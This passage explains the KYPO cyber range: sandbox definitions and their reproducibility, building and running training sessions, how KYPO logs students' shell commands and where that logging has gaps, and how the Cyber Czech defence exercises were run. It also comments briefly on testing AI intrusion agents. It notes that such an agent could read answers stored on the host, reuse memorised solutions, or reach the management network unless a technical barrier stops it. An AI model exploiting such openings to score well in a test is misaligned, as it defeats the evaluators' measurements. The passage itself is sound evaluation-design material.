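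The variables would also stop an AI intrusion agent that had memorised a published solution from submitting the old port number, but the agent would still know to look for Telnet and guess a password. To test whether an agent can find its way through an unfamiliar network, the author needs several topology definitions. Random values can change the difficulty slightly, because a program that tries passwords in ascending order reaches 1300 sooner than 1999.

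### What stays the same in a rebuilt sandbox

According to e-INFRA CZ, KYPO's developers emphasised repeatability, and readable text files and open-source tools entirely define the platform's machines, networks and trainings. This makes some parts of a sandbox more reproducible than others.

Masaryk University's *KYPO Cyber Range Platform Demo Training* recommends that the instructor enter the identifier of the latest commit, a saved state of all the files, as the repository version. Git computes this identifier from the contents, so it always refers to the same text. A branch name, such as `master`, is a poor substitute because it points to a new commit whenever someone saves a change to the branch.

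Fixing the commit keeps the number and names of the machines, the networks, the hosts' addresses and the requested configuration the same, so the claim of repeatability is sound for these parts of the sandbox. The software can still change, because it comes from elsewhere and the files contain only requests for it.

**Packages.** The web-server task gives no version numbers, so `apt` installs whatever version is on the package server that day. A new version may break the exercise, even if the software works properly. For example, if an exercise depends on a known bug in Apache and the latest package fixes it, the sandbox builds without any error but the task becomes impossible. Someone testing an AI intrusion agent might then mistake this for a failure by the agent.

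The remedy is to pin the packages by naming an exact version of each. Users following an early guide to Masaryk University's *Cyber Sandbox Creator*, a program that builds the same definitions on a laptop, installed the newest version of a supporting library. In a later guide, the university restricted the library to the 0.5 series, but this still allowed small updates, so an experimenter should specify a single version. She also needs to save the packages, because public servers may drop an old version after an update. Ansible roles from public collections must be pinned and saved too, which she can do by copying them into the repository.

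The topology definition identifies an image only by its label on one institution's cloud. Two universities can each have a `debian-9-x86_64` image with different updates, and an administrator can replace the image file without changing the label. Only some labels include a version number, such as `kali-linux-2019.4-amd64`.

Operating system images also go out of date. Masaryk University's *muni-kypo-images-wiki* lists the dates on which support for its operating systems ends. Support for Debian 10 and CentOS 7.9 ended in June 2024, for Windows 10 in October 2025 and for Debian 11 in June 2026. Kali has no such date because its developers update it continuously. A saved image doesn't change when support ends, but the servers from which a playbook downloads packages may, as Snellings found when Debian 9's packages moved to an archive. The remedy is to keep the image file, publish its checksum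 with the sandbox definition, and check the file against that checksum before each series of builds.

Rebuilding an old image from its Packer files is less reliable than keeping the image, because those files depend on downloads. To build Masaryk University's *Windows 10 Base image* for a local machine, the user has to download a driver disc from a Fedora website, at an address with no version number. Finished images can also disappear. When the team prepared a Kali image for the 2018 Cyber Czech exercise, its server built a new copy after every change to the files and deleted each copy after 24 hours, according to Masaryk University's instructions.

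Outside suppliers change their tools without regard to old exercises. In *Kali Vagrant Rebuilt*, Kali Linux's developers announced in 2025 that they no longer used Packer for their ready-made virtual machines. They also warned that the new machines wouldn't work on Microsoft's Hyper-V with older versions of Vagrant, a tool that creates virtual machines from a text file. An institution can guard against lost downloads by storing every file a build needs on its own servers. It can then check that nothing is missing by rebuilding the sandbox without an internet connection.

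Tasks can interfere with each other because of when they run, even when every file is the same. KYPO's *Docker Containers in Sandbox Definitions* describes a playbook that starts some containers and later has to restart the machine. The restart stops the containers, so their services are not running when KYPO finishes building the sandbox. Adding a last step to the playbook that starts the containers again fixes this. More generally, the definition's author should end with a check that every service responds, and discard any sandbox that fails it.

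Differences in speed are harder to remove. *Modelstamp* (2026), a paper on checking machine-learning files before a program loads them, pinned the software in its experiments and still warned that timing could differ between machines. Timing in a sandbox can differ in the same way. Using the same flavors on servers that do nothing else will reduce the variation, but the definition cannot eliminate it. An evaluator who compares how long attacks take should record the hardware and repeat the measurement.

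It is uncertain how quickly all this becomes a problem. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* reports a perception among practitioners that Ansible code written a week ago might become unusable. A week seems too short for a sandbox, because the complaint concerns live systems that administrators keep changing, while KYPO starts each sandbox from a fresh image. Snellings's experience suggests that problems with the operating system take a few years to appear. Packages can change much sooner, and a security update may arrive on any day.

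A sandbox definition alone gives a repeatable layout but only an approximate copy of the machines. For a long series of trials, the safest method is to build the sandbox once, check it, and save each machine's disk as a new image. Later builds can then start from those images without downloading anything. Images take much more storage and give up some of the flexibility that led Vykopal and colleagues to prefer text, but the exercise author can keep both, using the text to explain and edit the exercise and the images to repeat it.

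### Building the same definition on a laptop

Cyber Sandbox Creator builds a sandbox definition on an ordinary computer, creating the machines with VirtualBox and Vagrant instead of OpenStack. It reads the same `topology.yml` and provisioning files as KYPO.

The author runs `create-sandbox` with the name of the topology definition. This creates a folder containing a Vagrantfile, which describes the virtual machines in Vagrant's format, and Ansible files that set up the network. She can add her provisioning files and give the folder to students. Each student then runs `manage-sandbox build`. Vagrant downloads the base boxes, VirtualBox starts the virtual machines, and Ansible configures the network and installs the software. The command `manage-sandbox destroy` deletes everything.

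Vykopal and colleagues estimate that a laptop can run about five machines this way, so `small-sandbox` fits easily but a copy of a whole company network does not. The team has taught classes of up to 200 students this way, but instructors have to deal with every student's operating system and hardware. In the survey after the 2021 homework, 4 of the 45 respondents mentioned technical trouble, two of them because their computers lacked the resources to run the sandbox smoothly.

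Students also have the definition, which may contain the answers, on their own computers. Vykopal and colleagues therefore use KYPO for examinations and competitions. An AI intrusion agent with access to the computer that runs the sandbox could also read it. For an evaluator, Cyber Sandbox Creator is most useful for writing and debugging a definition cheaply before moving it to a cloud.

KYPO and Cyber Sandbox Creator produce similar but not identical sandboxes. *Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering* (2023) describes training sessions run on both platforms, and reports that the choice of platform did not affect the content of the training and that the data collection was equivalent. This is good evidence that an exercise can move between them, but it doesn't show that an attack takes as long on both or that every bug behaves the same way.

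The base boxes are the main difference. Vykopal and colleagues call them almost identical apart from the features and limits of each virtualisation system. The Windows 10 repository is supposed to produce images for both platforms, but according to its instructions, the VirtualBox one is "currently broken". A student could not use that image to build the documentation's version of `small-sandbox` on a laptop, because its `home` computer runs Windows. The student would need a Windows image from elsewhere, which might contain different software.

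Cyber Sandbox Creator is also ageing and has timing problems during setup. In the notes to an early version, Masaryk University listed the exact versions of Vagrant, VirtualBox and Ansible it had tested the tool with. It also warned that Ansible sometimes got stuck while connecting to a new machine, and advised users to try again after one type of VirtualBox error. Version 3.0.0 followed in January 2022, and the latest release the university lists is 3.1.0.

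### Equipment that text cannot rebuild

Some targets are physical equipment. *KYPO4INDUSTRY* (Čeleda, Vykopal and colleagues, 2020) describes a training room for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places like factories and waterworks. The team built 16 control panels, ten for tables and six on trolleys. Each contains programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and switch equipment on and off. These controllers are based on the Raspberry Pi. They read sensors for temperature, light and movement, and operate lights, a heating element and a motor that moves along a track.

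Čeleda and colleagues used physical hardware instead of a software model because they wanted students to watch an attack affect something physical. They acknowledge that virtual controllers are flexible and can imitate any number of devices, but argue that people used to real equipment may treat such a model as a computer game.

The setup is automated as far as possible. The controllers run Linux and Docker containers, so a central machine can send each one the software for an exercise. OpenStack provides the ordinary computers around them. If an attacker ruins the program on a controller, the instructor can reinstall it from a stored copy.

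A text file can specify a program that moves the motor, but the hardware must already be installed and wired, and the file can't guarantee that a sensor gives the same reading as last year. Another university would have to buy and assemble the parts, and small differences in wiring or calibration could change what an attack does. Deleting and rebuilding the virtual machines doesn't reset the equipment. A program could return the motor to its starting point, using its position sensors and the switch at each end of its track, but the heating element needs time to cool. With 16 panels, at most 16 attempts can run at once.

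## Building sandboxes, running a session and recording it

Once a sandbox definition is in a Git repository, an instructor can do almost everything else in KYPO's web portal. Suppose she expects 20 students and wants to give each a copy of `small-sandbox`. She first opens the resources page, which shows the machines, virtual processor cores and memory available in the cloud, according to the KYPO Cyber Range Platform (CRP) *Sandbox Agenda Overview*.

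She then creates a pool by choosing a sandbox definition and entering a size, which is the maximum number of sandboxes it can hold. Vykopal and colleagues usually set the size to the number of students plus a few spares. KYPO doesn't build anything until she presses an allocation button and chooses how many sandboxes she wants, so she can build one, check that the exercise works, and then build the rest.

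KYPO ties each pool to the revision of the sandbox definition that was current when the instructor created the pool. If the author later commits a change, the instructor needs to create a new pool to use it, as KYPO CRP's *Pool* explains. This is a nuisance while the author is still fixing mistakes, but it means all 20 students get sandboxes built from the same files.

### The stages of a build

KYPO builds each sandbox in three stages: it creates the machines, sets up their networking and runs the author's playbook. In the second stage it also copies the users' SSH keys to the machines, as KYPO CRP's *Sandboxes Overview* explains.

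The portal marks each stage as queued, running, finished or failed. The instructor can open a failed stage and should find an error message there. A failure in the first stage probably comes from the cloud, which may have run out of capacity, while a failure in the third usually means a problem with the playbook or with a server it downloads from.

The instructor can restart the second and third stages but not the first. If the first stage fails, she has to delete the sandbox and build another. The portal has a command that deletes all failed sandboxes at once.

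Suppose the playbook asks for the package `php5`, which Debian 9 no longer has. The first two stages finish, and the third fails in all 20 sandboxes. Restarting the stage won't help, so the author has to correct the playbook and commit the change. The instructor then has to create a new pool, because the old one still uses the old revision. A restart helps if the cause was temporary, such as a package server that was down for a few minutes.

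### How many sandboxes fit on a server

Each copy of `small-sandbox` has two hosts, two routers and a management machine, so 20 copies make 100 virtual machines. The hosts and routers all use the small flavor that Masaryk University recommends, with one virtual core, 2,048 MB of memory and 20 GB of disk. If the management machine is the same size, the class needs 100 virtual cores, 200 GiB of memory and 2,000 GB of disk. (A GiB is about 7% more than a GB.)

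That is too much for the 16-core, 128 GB server specified in the university's production requirements. Virtual cores can share physical ones because most of a class's machines are idle most of the time, but memory is harder to share. At 10 GiB per sandbox, 12 copies would use nearly all of the server's memory.

Bokri measured the limit on a larger server at Cylab on 21 November 2025. His sandbox had four machines: one for the student, a vulnerable web server, a router and a management machine. He gave the first three only 8 GB of disk each, and the student's machine and the router only 512 MB of memory. The following table compares his 30 sandboxes with the class of 20:

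| | 20 copies of `small-sandbox` | Bokri's 30 sandboxes | Bokri's server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines | 100 | 120 | |
| Processors | 100 virtual cores | 120 virtual cores | 56 CPUs |
| Memory | 200 GiB | 120 GiB | 251 GiB |
| Disk | 2,000 GB | 1,230 GB | 1.7 TB |

The totals for Bokri's sandboxes are 30 times his figures for one. His own totals of 90 virtual cores and 1,312 GB of disk look like arithmetic errors.

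Disk space ran out first. The sandboxes shared the disk with four other virtual machines and the stored operating-system images, and together they filled it. KYPO's overview still showed room for more machines, cores, memory, networks and network ports, but it does not show disk space, so Bokri had to check OpenStack's own figures to see the problem. An instructor who checks only the portal could start a build that cannot finish.

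With the recommended flavor, Bokri's server would have had disk space for only about 12 copies of `small-sandbox`. If the hosts and routers had 8 GB disks instead, all 20 copies would fit in about 980 GB, although memory would then be tight. The flavor therefore affects how many sandboxes fit at least as much as the number of machines does.

The participants practised exploiting Log4Shell, a flaw in a Java logging library that lets an attacker run code on a server by getting it to log specially written text. Bokri created extra accounts to increase the load. He monitored the cluster that ran KYPO's services and the private network through which outside partners connected, and reported no incidents.

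But the load seems to have been very light. Bokri did not say how many people took part, and the private network's counter showed about 149 KiB of traffic for the whole day, less than many single web pages. Either hardly anyone worked through that connection or the counter missed most of the traffic. The test is good evidence that one server can hold 30 small sandboxes at once, but not that 30 people can work hard in them at the same time.

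In 2021, Vykopal and colleagues listed a "cloud of tens of servers" as KYPO's required hardware, and they usually taught classes of 10 to 30 on it. Bokri fit a class of that size on one server by keeping the machines small, which suggests that a class needs less hardware than the developers once indicated.

### Tasks, answers and hints

Students use the sandbox's network to work through the tasks in the training definition, a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The instructor can write the definition in the portal's editor, copy an existing one, or import a file from a colleague.

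A linear training definition is a series of levels, which some papers call phases. An information level might give a background story, an access level explains how to connect, and an assessment level contains a test or questionnaire. In a training level, the student has to do something in the sandbox to find an answer, a short piece of text that proves she solved the task. She can't go on to the next level until she submits it.

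Vykopal and colleagues give an example from a game called *Secret Laboratory*. The student has to find a vulnerable service on a server and submit its name and version. The task is worth 100 points, and the author expects it to take five minutes. There are three hints, which deduct 10, 10 and 15 points. The first recommends nmap, a program that scans a machine for open ports and identifies the services behind them. The second gives the port, and the third explains which option makes nmap report versions. A student who opens all three can still earn 65 points. If she remains stuck, she can display a worked solution with the complete command.

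The fixed order lets students practise the stages of an attack in sequence, unlike competitions in which players can choose any task. But it also means one difficult level could block everything after it, which is why the solutions are important.

Each training's author sets the penalties for using help. In Masaryk University's demonstration training, one hint deducts 50 points, another deducts none, and displaying the solution carries a penalty. That training allows 10 wrong answers, whereas *Secret Laboratory* allows 100. Scores from different trainings are therefore not comparable, even when both tasks are worth 100 points.

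Authors can also list the commands they expect students to use. KYPO can then graph each student's path beside the reference solution, although KYPO CRP's *Trainings Overview* calls this feature a prototype. Once an author releases a definition, nobody can edit it without first withdrawing the release, as KYPO CRP's *Linear Training Definition* explains. This protects a class from changes mid-session.

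### Opening the session

The instructor creates a training instance, which connects the training definition to the pool for a limited time. She enters a title and the start and end times, chooses the definition, and assigns an unlocked pool. KYPO completes the access token, and she gives it to the students. The sandboxes are already built, so a student who enters the token gets one without waiting. Different classes can run at the same time because each has its own token.

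During the session, the instructor watches a dashboard with a row of coloured bars for each student, one bar per completed level. A dot marks a hint and a tick marks a displayed solution, so she can quickly see who may need help.

Afterwards she can export the results as a ZIP archive. According to KYPO CRP's *Training Instance*, the archive contains the training definition, basic information about the sandbox definition and each student's run, and two folders, one for records of portal events and one for records of commands. KYPO CRP's *Training Workflow* advises her to delete the pool at the end to free cloud resources. She should first save anything else she needs from the machines, because deleting the pool also deletes their disks.

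### What KYPO records

*Detecting Unsuccessful Students in Cybersecurity Exercises in Two Different Learning Environments* (2024) distinguishes KYPO's event logs from its command logs. The portal logs an event when a student starts a level, opens a hint or submits an answer. For example, the entry for a wrong answer contains the submitted text, the student's score, the time, and ID numbers for the student, level and sandbox.

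Recording commands is harder because students type them on the sandbox machines. *Toolset for Collecting Shell Commands and Its Application in Hands-on Cybersecurity Training* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to do this in Bash, the usual Linux command line. Bash processes a setting called `PS0` after reading a command and before running it. The toolset uses this setting to call a small program that copies the command into the machine's own log.

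The machine then sends the entry over the management network using Syslog, a standard protocol for log messages. Normally, a log server in the sandbox receives the entry and forwards it, signed and encrypted, to a central store. The store uses Elasticsearch, a database for searching large numbers of records, with companion programs that convert and display the entries. If the connection fails, the machine keeps new entries in memory and sends them later.

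Vykopal and colleagues published this entry for a student who tried to log in to a server as `alice`:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | `2021-02-17T09:17:33+02:00` | When she submitted the command |
| `username` | `root` | The account she was using |
| `hostname` | `client` | The machine she typed it on |
| `host_ip` | `10.10.40.5` | That machine's address |
| `wd` | `/home` | The folder she was in |
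| `cmd` | `ssh alice@server` | The full command |
| `cmd_type` | `bash-command` | The program that received it |
| `sandbox_id` | `1` | Her sandbox |

The other common value of `cmd_type` is for Metasploit, a program with its own command line for running known exploits. Each entry identifies the sandbox but not the person, so if two students share a sandbox, you can't tell from the log which of them typed a command.

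The machines synchronise their clocks over the network. *Smart Environment for Adaptive Learning of Cybersecurity Skills* (Vykopal, Seda and colleagues, 2023) calls this a key requirement because it lets an analyst match a command to the level the student was working on.

### Actions that leave no entry

The log records the commands a student submits but not their results. Bash makes each entry before it runs the command, so the entry contains neither the output nor the return code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. The entry for `ssh alice@server` is the same whether or not the login worked. A correct answer in the portal shows that the student eventually succeeded, but not which attempt worked. EDURange, an American teaching platform, records output as well as input.

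Švábenský and colleagues list other actions that their tools miss:

- changes to a command before the student presses Enter;
- control keys such as Ctrl+C, which stops a running program;
- replies to a program's questions, such as a password;
- mouse clicks;
- network traffic and changes to files;
- everything on Windows machines.

The last gap affects the documentation's version of `small-sandbox`, where the computer open to users runs Windows. Bokri's Log4Shell exercise has a different problem, because KYPO would probably record how the student prepared the attack but miss everything she did after it succeeded. A successful attack gives her a command line on the web server through a network connection. What she types there goes to a program already running on her own machine, and the server's command line, opened this way, usually ignores `PS0`.

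A student with administrator rights can also switch off the logging, and in the sample entry the student is `root`, the Linux administrator. Entries that have already reached the central store are safe. Švábenský and colleagues expect the instructor to notice if a machine stops sending entries, but a student who is reading or taking a break doesn't produce any either.

Organisers who block the management network so that students can't use it as a shortcut presumably also stop the command log.

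KYPO's original requirements included network flows and captured packets, but neither is in the archive the instructor exports. An author who needs them has to set up the recording herself, for example on the sandbox's routers.

### Classroom use

From 2019 to 2021, about 380 students took part in 31 sessions on KYPO or its laptop counterpart, Cyber Sandbox Creator, according to Vykopal and colleagues. They included university students, professionals and high-school students in a national competition. *CTF as a Service* mentions training exercises with hundreds of participants, but these sessions averaged about 12. Brno University of Technology and the Swedish Defence Research Agency installed KYPO on their own clouds.

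KYPO also uses the records to adjust a training while it is running. In an adaptive training, each phase has several versions of the same task, from the hardest to the easiest. Before a phase begins, KYPO checks whether the student answered the relevant questions in an opening test. It also checks whether she completed earlier phases with the expected commands, the right answers, in time and without displaying the solution. The instructor gives each condition a weight. KYPO adds up the weights of the conditions the student met and divides by the sum of all the weights, which gives a score *f* between 0 and 1. If she displayed the solution to a phase, she gets no credit for her commands, answers or time in that phase.

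With *n* versions of the task, the student gets version number

trunc(*n* × (1 − *f*)) + 1,

where trunc drops the decimals and version 1 is the hardest. If there are three versions and she scores 0.5, the calculation is trunc(1.5) + 1, so she gets the second. A score of 0 always gives her the easiest.

Vykopal, Seda and their colleagues tried this with 114 participants in ten sessions between December 2020 and November 2021. In one training, all 65 supervised students finished. The model assigned 23 of them the hardest version of the second phase, 16 the middle one and 26 the easiest, so it did separate them. The easiest version of each task in that training included the step-by-step solution, which makes the completion rate less impressive. In the other training, where the easier version gave only a hint, 18 of 21 finalists from a national competition finished.

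### What researchers learned from the commands

*Student Assessment in Cybersecurity Training Automated by Pattern Mining and Clustering* examined 8,834 commands from 113 trainees, who attended 18 sessions between August 2019 and February 2021. Seventy-two of the trainees took a training that required Metasploit, and the other 41 took one that required cracking the password of a ZIP file.

According to the command history, one student ran the password cracker 24 times in about five minutes, often repeating combinations of options that had already failed. The student then stopped for four minutes before entering a correct command. The researchers inferred that the student had probably gone to find help. An instructor could see this by reading the log, but reading thousands of commands for every class isn't practical, so the researchers tried two automatic methods.

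The first, pattern mining, looks for frequent combinations and sequences. One kind of pattern is a rule of the form "if X, then Y". Its support is the share of all cases that contain both X and Y, and its confidence is the share of cases with X that also have Y. For example, the researchers found that 64% of Metasploit commands were quickly followed by another command, with a support of 23%. They suggested that trainees might have been entering simple commands in quick succession or working by trial and error.

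The 64% needs to be compared with how common short gaps were overall. The study's other rules imply that medium gaps followed about 19% of commands in that training and long gaps about 16%, which leaves roughly 65% for short gaps and a few that the researchers left unclassified. Metasploit commands were therefore about as likely as any others to be followed by a short gap, so the rule is not evidence of trial and error.

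The finding about nmap is stronger, since long gaps followed it in 72% of cases. But the log doesn't record when a command finishes, so a long gap may mean that the student found nmap difficult or that the scan took a long time. The researchers mention both explanations.

Sequences were more useful for improving the exercises. Most trainees skipped Metasploit's search command and went straight to the right exploit, which suggests that they had taken a hint. In the ZIP training, most needed two or three attempts to connect by SSH. About a third listed folder contents excessively, with 17 such commands in one pattern. The researchers recommended allowing for repeated attempts at the SSH task and making it clearer which file to look for in the folders.

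The second method, clustering, groups trainees whose histories are similar. The researchers first compared how often each trainee used each tool. In the Metasploit training, this produced groups of 31, 14 and 5 and left 22 trainees ungrouped. The group of 14 configured the exploit in fewer attempts but used many more commands to move between folders, probably because they had trouble finding the files. In the ZIP training, only 13 of the 41 trainees formed a group.

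The researchers then repeated the clustering with five other measures, including the average gap between commands and the number of times a trainee asked for help. The new groups hardly overlapped with the old ones. This is a serious weakness in using clustering to sort students into types, because the types depend on what the instructor chooses to measure.

The algorithm labelled trainees who fitted no group as outliers. One scanned the network with two other tools instead of nmap, and another tried combinations of a password cracker's options by brute force. The researchers had to read the commands themselves to tell an alternative solution from an unproductive approach.

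Other researchers can try their own methods on similar records. *Hands-on cybersecurity training behavior data for process mining* (Ošlejšek, Macák and Dočkalová Burská, 2023) provides 11,757 entries from two exercises with 52 and 42 participants. Portal events appear in the same files as Bash and Metasploit commands, so an analyst can follow a trainee from the first command in a level to the submitted answer.

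## Running the Cyber Czech national exercises

Cyber Czech is a series of Czech national exercises in which teams of security staff spend a day defending an unfamiliar network against experienced attackers. They have to work out for themselves what is going wrong and what to deal with first, whereas students in KYPO's classroom sessions get one task at a time from the portal. The first exercise took place in Brno on 6 and 7 October 2015, and a vice-rector of Masaryk University called it the first stress test of the whole KYPO facility.

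### The editions

The National Security Authority (NBÚ) organised the 2015 exercise, according to Masaryk University's press release *Úřady cvičily boj proti kybernetickým útokům* (2015). The university's later history of KYPO names the National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) as its partner that year, but NÚKIB was created in 2017, according to slides published by ITAPA, a Slovak conference.

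The fullest account of the series is by Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues (2017), in *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range*. They counted six runs from 2015 to 2017, with about 120 learners in total, and named a part of NBÚ as their partner. The following runs have published details:

| Run | What the teams defended | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | A major power plant | Five teams from ministries and other public bodies |
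| October 2016 | A railway network | 24 people in six teams, from the state, companies and security forces |
| "Third round" of 2016 | Not stated | Included people from several southern European countries |
| May 2017 | A railway administration | 20 people in five teams from Central Europe |
| March 2019 | Critical infrastructure | 20 people in five teams, from Czech public bodies and critical infrastructure |

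NBÚ made the second edition harder after feedback from participants in the first. According to Masaryk University's *Experti cvičili obranu železniční sítě před hackery* (2016), the new network had more devices and services, and the teams had to answer questions from real journalists. In the scenario, anger over migration had led to violence and hacking, an earlier incident had ended in a fatal train collision, and a shipment of nuclear waste was travelling by rail.

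Masaryk University's *Third round of cyber exercise Cyber Czech is taking place* mentions the foreign participants. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues, 2017) studied the May 2017 run, which was probably one of the six. *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* (Tovarňák, Špaček and Vykopal, 2020) described the March 2019 run, by which time NÚKIB was the partner. In one place, the paper calls the exercise network the "Cyber Czech 2018" network, so the March run may have repeated the previous year's edition.

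KYPO hosted all of these exercises. NÚKIB wrote on its exercises page that "until now" it had developed Cyber Czech with Masaryk University and held it on KYPO. The page is undated, but it links to material from 2019, so it can't be older than that.

It is unclear whether the series continued after March 2019, or what platform any later national technical exercise used. NÚKIB counted 14 national and international exercises in 2021, including Health Czech, the first Czech cybersecurity exercise for the health sector, which it held again in 2022. The Cyber Policy Portal lists two national exercises for 2023, neither of a type that needs a cyber range: TELCO23, a discussion exercise for telecoms companies, and Comm Czech, which tests whether organisations can reach each other in a crisis.

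Cyber Czech is modelled on Locked Shields, NATO's large annual defence exercise, which ran on a separate Estonian range when Čeleda and colleagues described it in 2015. In April 2026, NÚKIB was part of a Polish-Czech team that finished fourth of sixteen in Locked Shields (CZ DEFENCE, *NÚKIB, as Part of the Polish-Czech Team, Placed Fourth in Locked Shields*, 2026).

### Four teams

Cyber Czech follows the usual division of such exercises into coloured teams:

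- **Blue teams** are the learners, usually four to a team. They play emergency security staff sent into an organisation whose network attackers have already compromised.
- **The Red team** attacks. Its members were professionals from the state's cybersecurity centre and the university.
- **The White team** writes the story, enforces the rules and referees. It also sends the Blue teams tasks, called injects, in the role of journalists, police or the coordinator of the whole operation.
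- **The Green team** builds the network and repairs it when something fails for reasons outside the story.

The exercises had about as many organisers as learners. The team sizes that Vykopal and colleagues published add up to 24 learners and 25 organisers. About 40 people were present at the smaller runs, 20 of them learners.

KYPO works through a web browser, but the organisers still brought everyone to Brno. Čeleda and colleagues thought that people from different institutions might keep cooperating after meeting, and that changes would be easier to manage in one building. The Blue teams sat at separate tables in the KYPO laboratory, and the Red team worked in another room. In 2019, defenders, attackers and the people playing employees could contact each other only by email inside the exercise network.

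### The network

The exercise network had about 110 machines in the first edition. One part simulated the internet and contained mail servers, name servers and the attackers' machines. In the rest, each Blue team had its own copy of the organisation's network. Each copy had a demilitarised zone (DMZ) for machines that outsiders can reach, such as a public web server, and internal areas for desktops and servers. By 2017 the organisers had added industrial control systems.

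The copies in the 2019 network were identical, including their internal addresses, which made them easier to build. A central gateway kept them apart by translating the addresses. For example, the machine `ops-desktop1` had the address 10.0.3.32 inside every copy, but the second team's machine appeared outside its copy as 10.2.3.32. Each team saw only its own network and what looked like the internet.

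The gateway also gave the attackers 28 ranges of public addresses. If a Blue team blocked an attacker's address, the attacker could immediately switch to another. Blocking addresses alone therefore could not keep attackers out, as is often the case on the real internet.

Every device except some Android tablets was also connected to a management network, which the Green team used for repairs and for collecting scores. The organisers protected this network by forbidding teams to touch it. That rule is reasonable protection when the participants are invited professionals with reputations to lose, but keeping out an AI intrusion agent would also require a technical barrier.

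### Six hours of attacks

The participants got access to their network on the first day. In May 2017, they had three hours to explore it and repair any weaknesses they found without being attacked by the Red team. The organisers kept this period short so that participants would work under pressure and make mistakes.

The attacks came on the second day and lasted six hours. Vykopal and colleagues described a fixed order: the attackers scan the network, break into the machines that offer public services, use them to reach internal machines, and finally try to shut down a critical system. Tovarňák and colleagues published the schedule for 2019, which had 16 entries. This is a condensed version:

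| Hours from start | Planned attacks | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–1:00 | Scanning, then denial of service | DMZ |
| 1:00–2:40 | Web attacks, phishing, ransomware | DMZ and users' desktops |
| 2:30–4:00 | Denial of service, data leaks, sabotage of a critical application | DMZ, desktops and servers |
| 4:30–5:30 | More sabotage and denial of service | Servers and DMZ |
| 5:30–6:00 | Sabotage of everything else, and a last attack on a critical application | Whole network |

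People playing ordinary employees kept working and asked the Blue teams for help. A team lost points whenever a required service was unavailable, so it could not simply disconnect everything.

### How the scoring worked

Each team began the May 2017 exercise with 100,000 points. A monitoring system automatically deducted points while required services were down. People entered all other points by hand. The Red team deducted points for successful attacks, with a smaller penalty for partial success. The White team scored the replies to injects. The Green team deducted points for help, such as resetting a machine to its original state. In 2015, a team could also give up points for ten minutes of direct access to a machine, simulating a walk to the server room.

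Vykopal and colleagues published the final scoreboard for 2017:

| Points for | T1 | T5 | T2 | T4 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping services running | 91,843 | 92,230 | 81,280 | 74,518 | 85,756 |
| Successful attacks | −8,500 | −5,000 | −10,750 | −11,000 | −12,000 |
| Communication | 9,000 | 3,600 | 6,425 | 6,650 | 2,475 |
| Requests from users | −1,100 | −400 | −4,000 | 0 | −1,700 |
| Help from the Green team | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4,000 | −9,500 |
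| Final score | 91,243 | 90,430 | 72,955 | 66,168 | 65,031 |

T5 kept its services running longer than T1, lost fewer points to attacks and served its users better. It came second, 813 points behind, because T1 earned 5,400 more points for communication. That may be the right result for an exercise meant to teach communication, but the total score is a poor measure of how well a team resisted intrusion, and a slightly stricter marker could have reversed the first two places.

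T3 came last mainly because it asked for so much help. It ranked third for keeping services running, and would have finished ahead of T4 without the penalties for access.

Speaking for the organisers in 2015, an NBÚ spokeswoman said the aim was not to name a winner. The organisers still displayed the scores live because they wanted the exercise to be stressful and competitive.

### Months of preparation

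Vykopal and colleagues divided the work into preparation, dry run, execution, evaluation and repetition. Preparation took most of the effort and typically lasted several months. The organisers first set the learning objectives, then wrote the story and the scenario, and built the network to fit them. They also decided how many points each service, attack and inject was worth. Meanwhile, they sent the learners a questionnaire about their skills and used the answers to form balanced teams.

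The Red and White teams then tested everything in a full-day workshop without defenders. The dry run followed after corrections, as a complete rehearsal on the final timetable with invited test teams.

The developers did not publish the total working hours or cost of an exercise. If all 25 organisers worked on both days, the exercise would take 50 working days of staff time, and a dry run with the same staff would take another 50. This rough minimum excludes the months of preparation and the evaluation.

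Repeating an exercise took the organisers much less work, because they already had the network and the scenario and could skip the dry run after one or two repetitions. This is a strong reason to run the same edition several times.

### What went wrong

The questionnaires proved inaccurate. The Cyber Czech team knew very little about its participants, unlike organisers of a university course, who know what their students have studied. The team learned to ask participants which tools they used to detect attacks rather than how experienced they were at detecting them, and it planned to replace the questionnaires with short tests and practical tasks.

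Wiki descriptions of the network soon went out of date, which delayed repairs. The team recommended describing the machines in Ansible instead, as KYPO's sandbox definitions now do.

The dry run could also make the scoring worse if organisers adjusted it to suit test teams that were stronger or weaker than the real ones.

Some participants got stuck however hard they tried. The White team gave them hints, but had to guide every team equally to keep the contest fair. It was also hard to tell who needed a hint. During the first day, a service that stopped working probably meant a team had made a mistake, but once the attacks had started, the team might have switched it off for a good reason.

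The organisers could automate less of the exercise than they would have liked. The attacks followed a script, so the Red team could partly automate them, but a person had to step in if, for example, a program looked for a file that a Blue team had moved. The organisers also knew of no program that could imitate typical internet users and was easy to install in the exercise, so people played the employees.

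### Late feedback

The best-known problem was that participants found out too late what had happened to them. They saw only their scores during the exercise, and the organisers gave a short talk immediately afterwards. The Red team explained its attacks properly at a later half-day workshop, which took time to prepare. After the 2015 exercise, NBÚ's director expected the full evaluation at the end of October, about three weeks later.

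For the May 2017 run, the developers built a timeline from data already in the scoring system. Half an hour after the exercise ended, participants could open a graph of their team's score. Coloured dots marked the points that people had entered by hand, and each dot displayed the reason. Participants could click a dot to report, for example, whether they had noticed the attack at the time.

The response to the timeline was positive but lukewarm. Vykopal and colleagues recorded 18 participants using it, for between 1 minute 22 seconds and 8 minutes 27 seconds. Only seven commented on individual penalties. Thirteen people rated its usefulness at an average of 3.53 out of 5, and the winning team gave it the lowest rating. Three teams wanted to know how an attack had happened as well as what it was. The study had no comparison group and didn't test what anyone had learned, so it mainly shows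 that participants will look at feedback if they get it quickly.

One participant noticed that attacks appeared on the timeline much later than they had happened. The Red team had entered the penalties late, and the scoring record gives the time of entry. This is a minor annoyance for a participant, but it would ruin an analysis of how fast defenders react.

Participants rated the exercise itself more favourably, giving it 3.85 out of 5 for usefulness and 3.8 for difficulty. The last-placed team gave it 5 for both, so its poor result evidently didn't discourage it.

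### The published dataset

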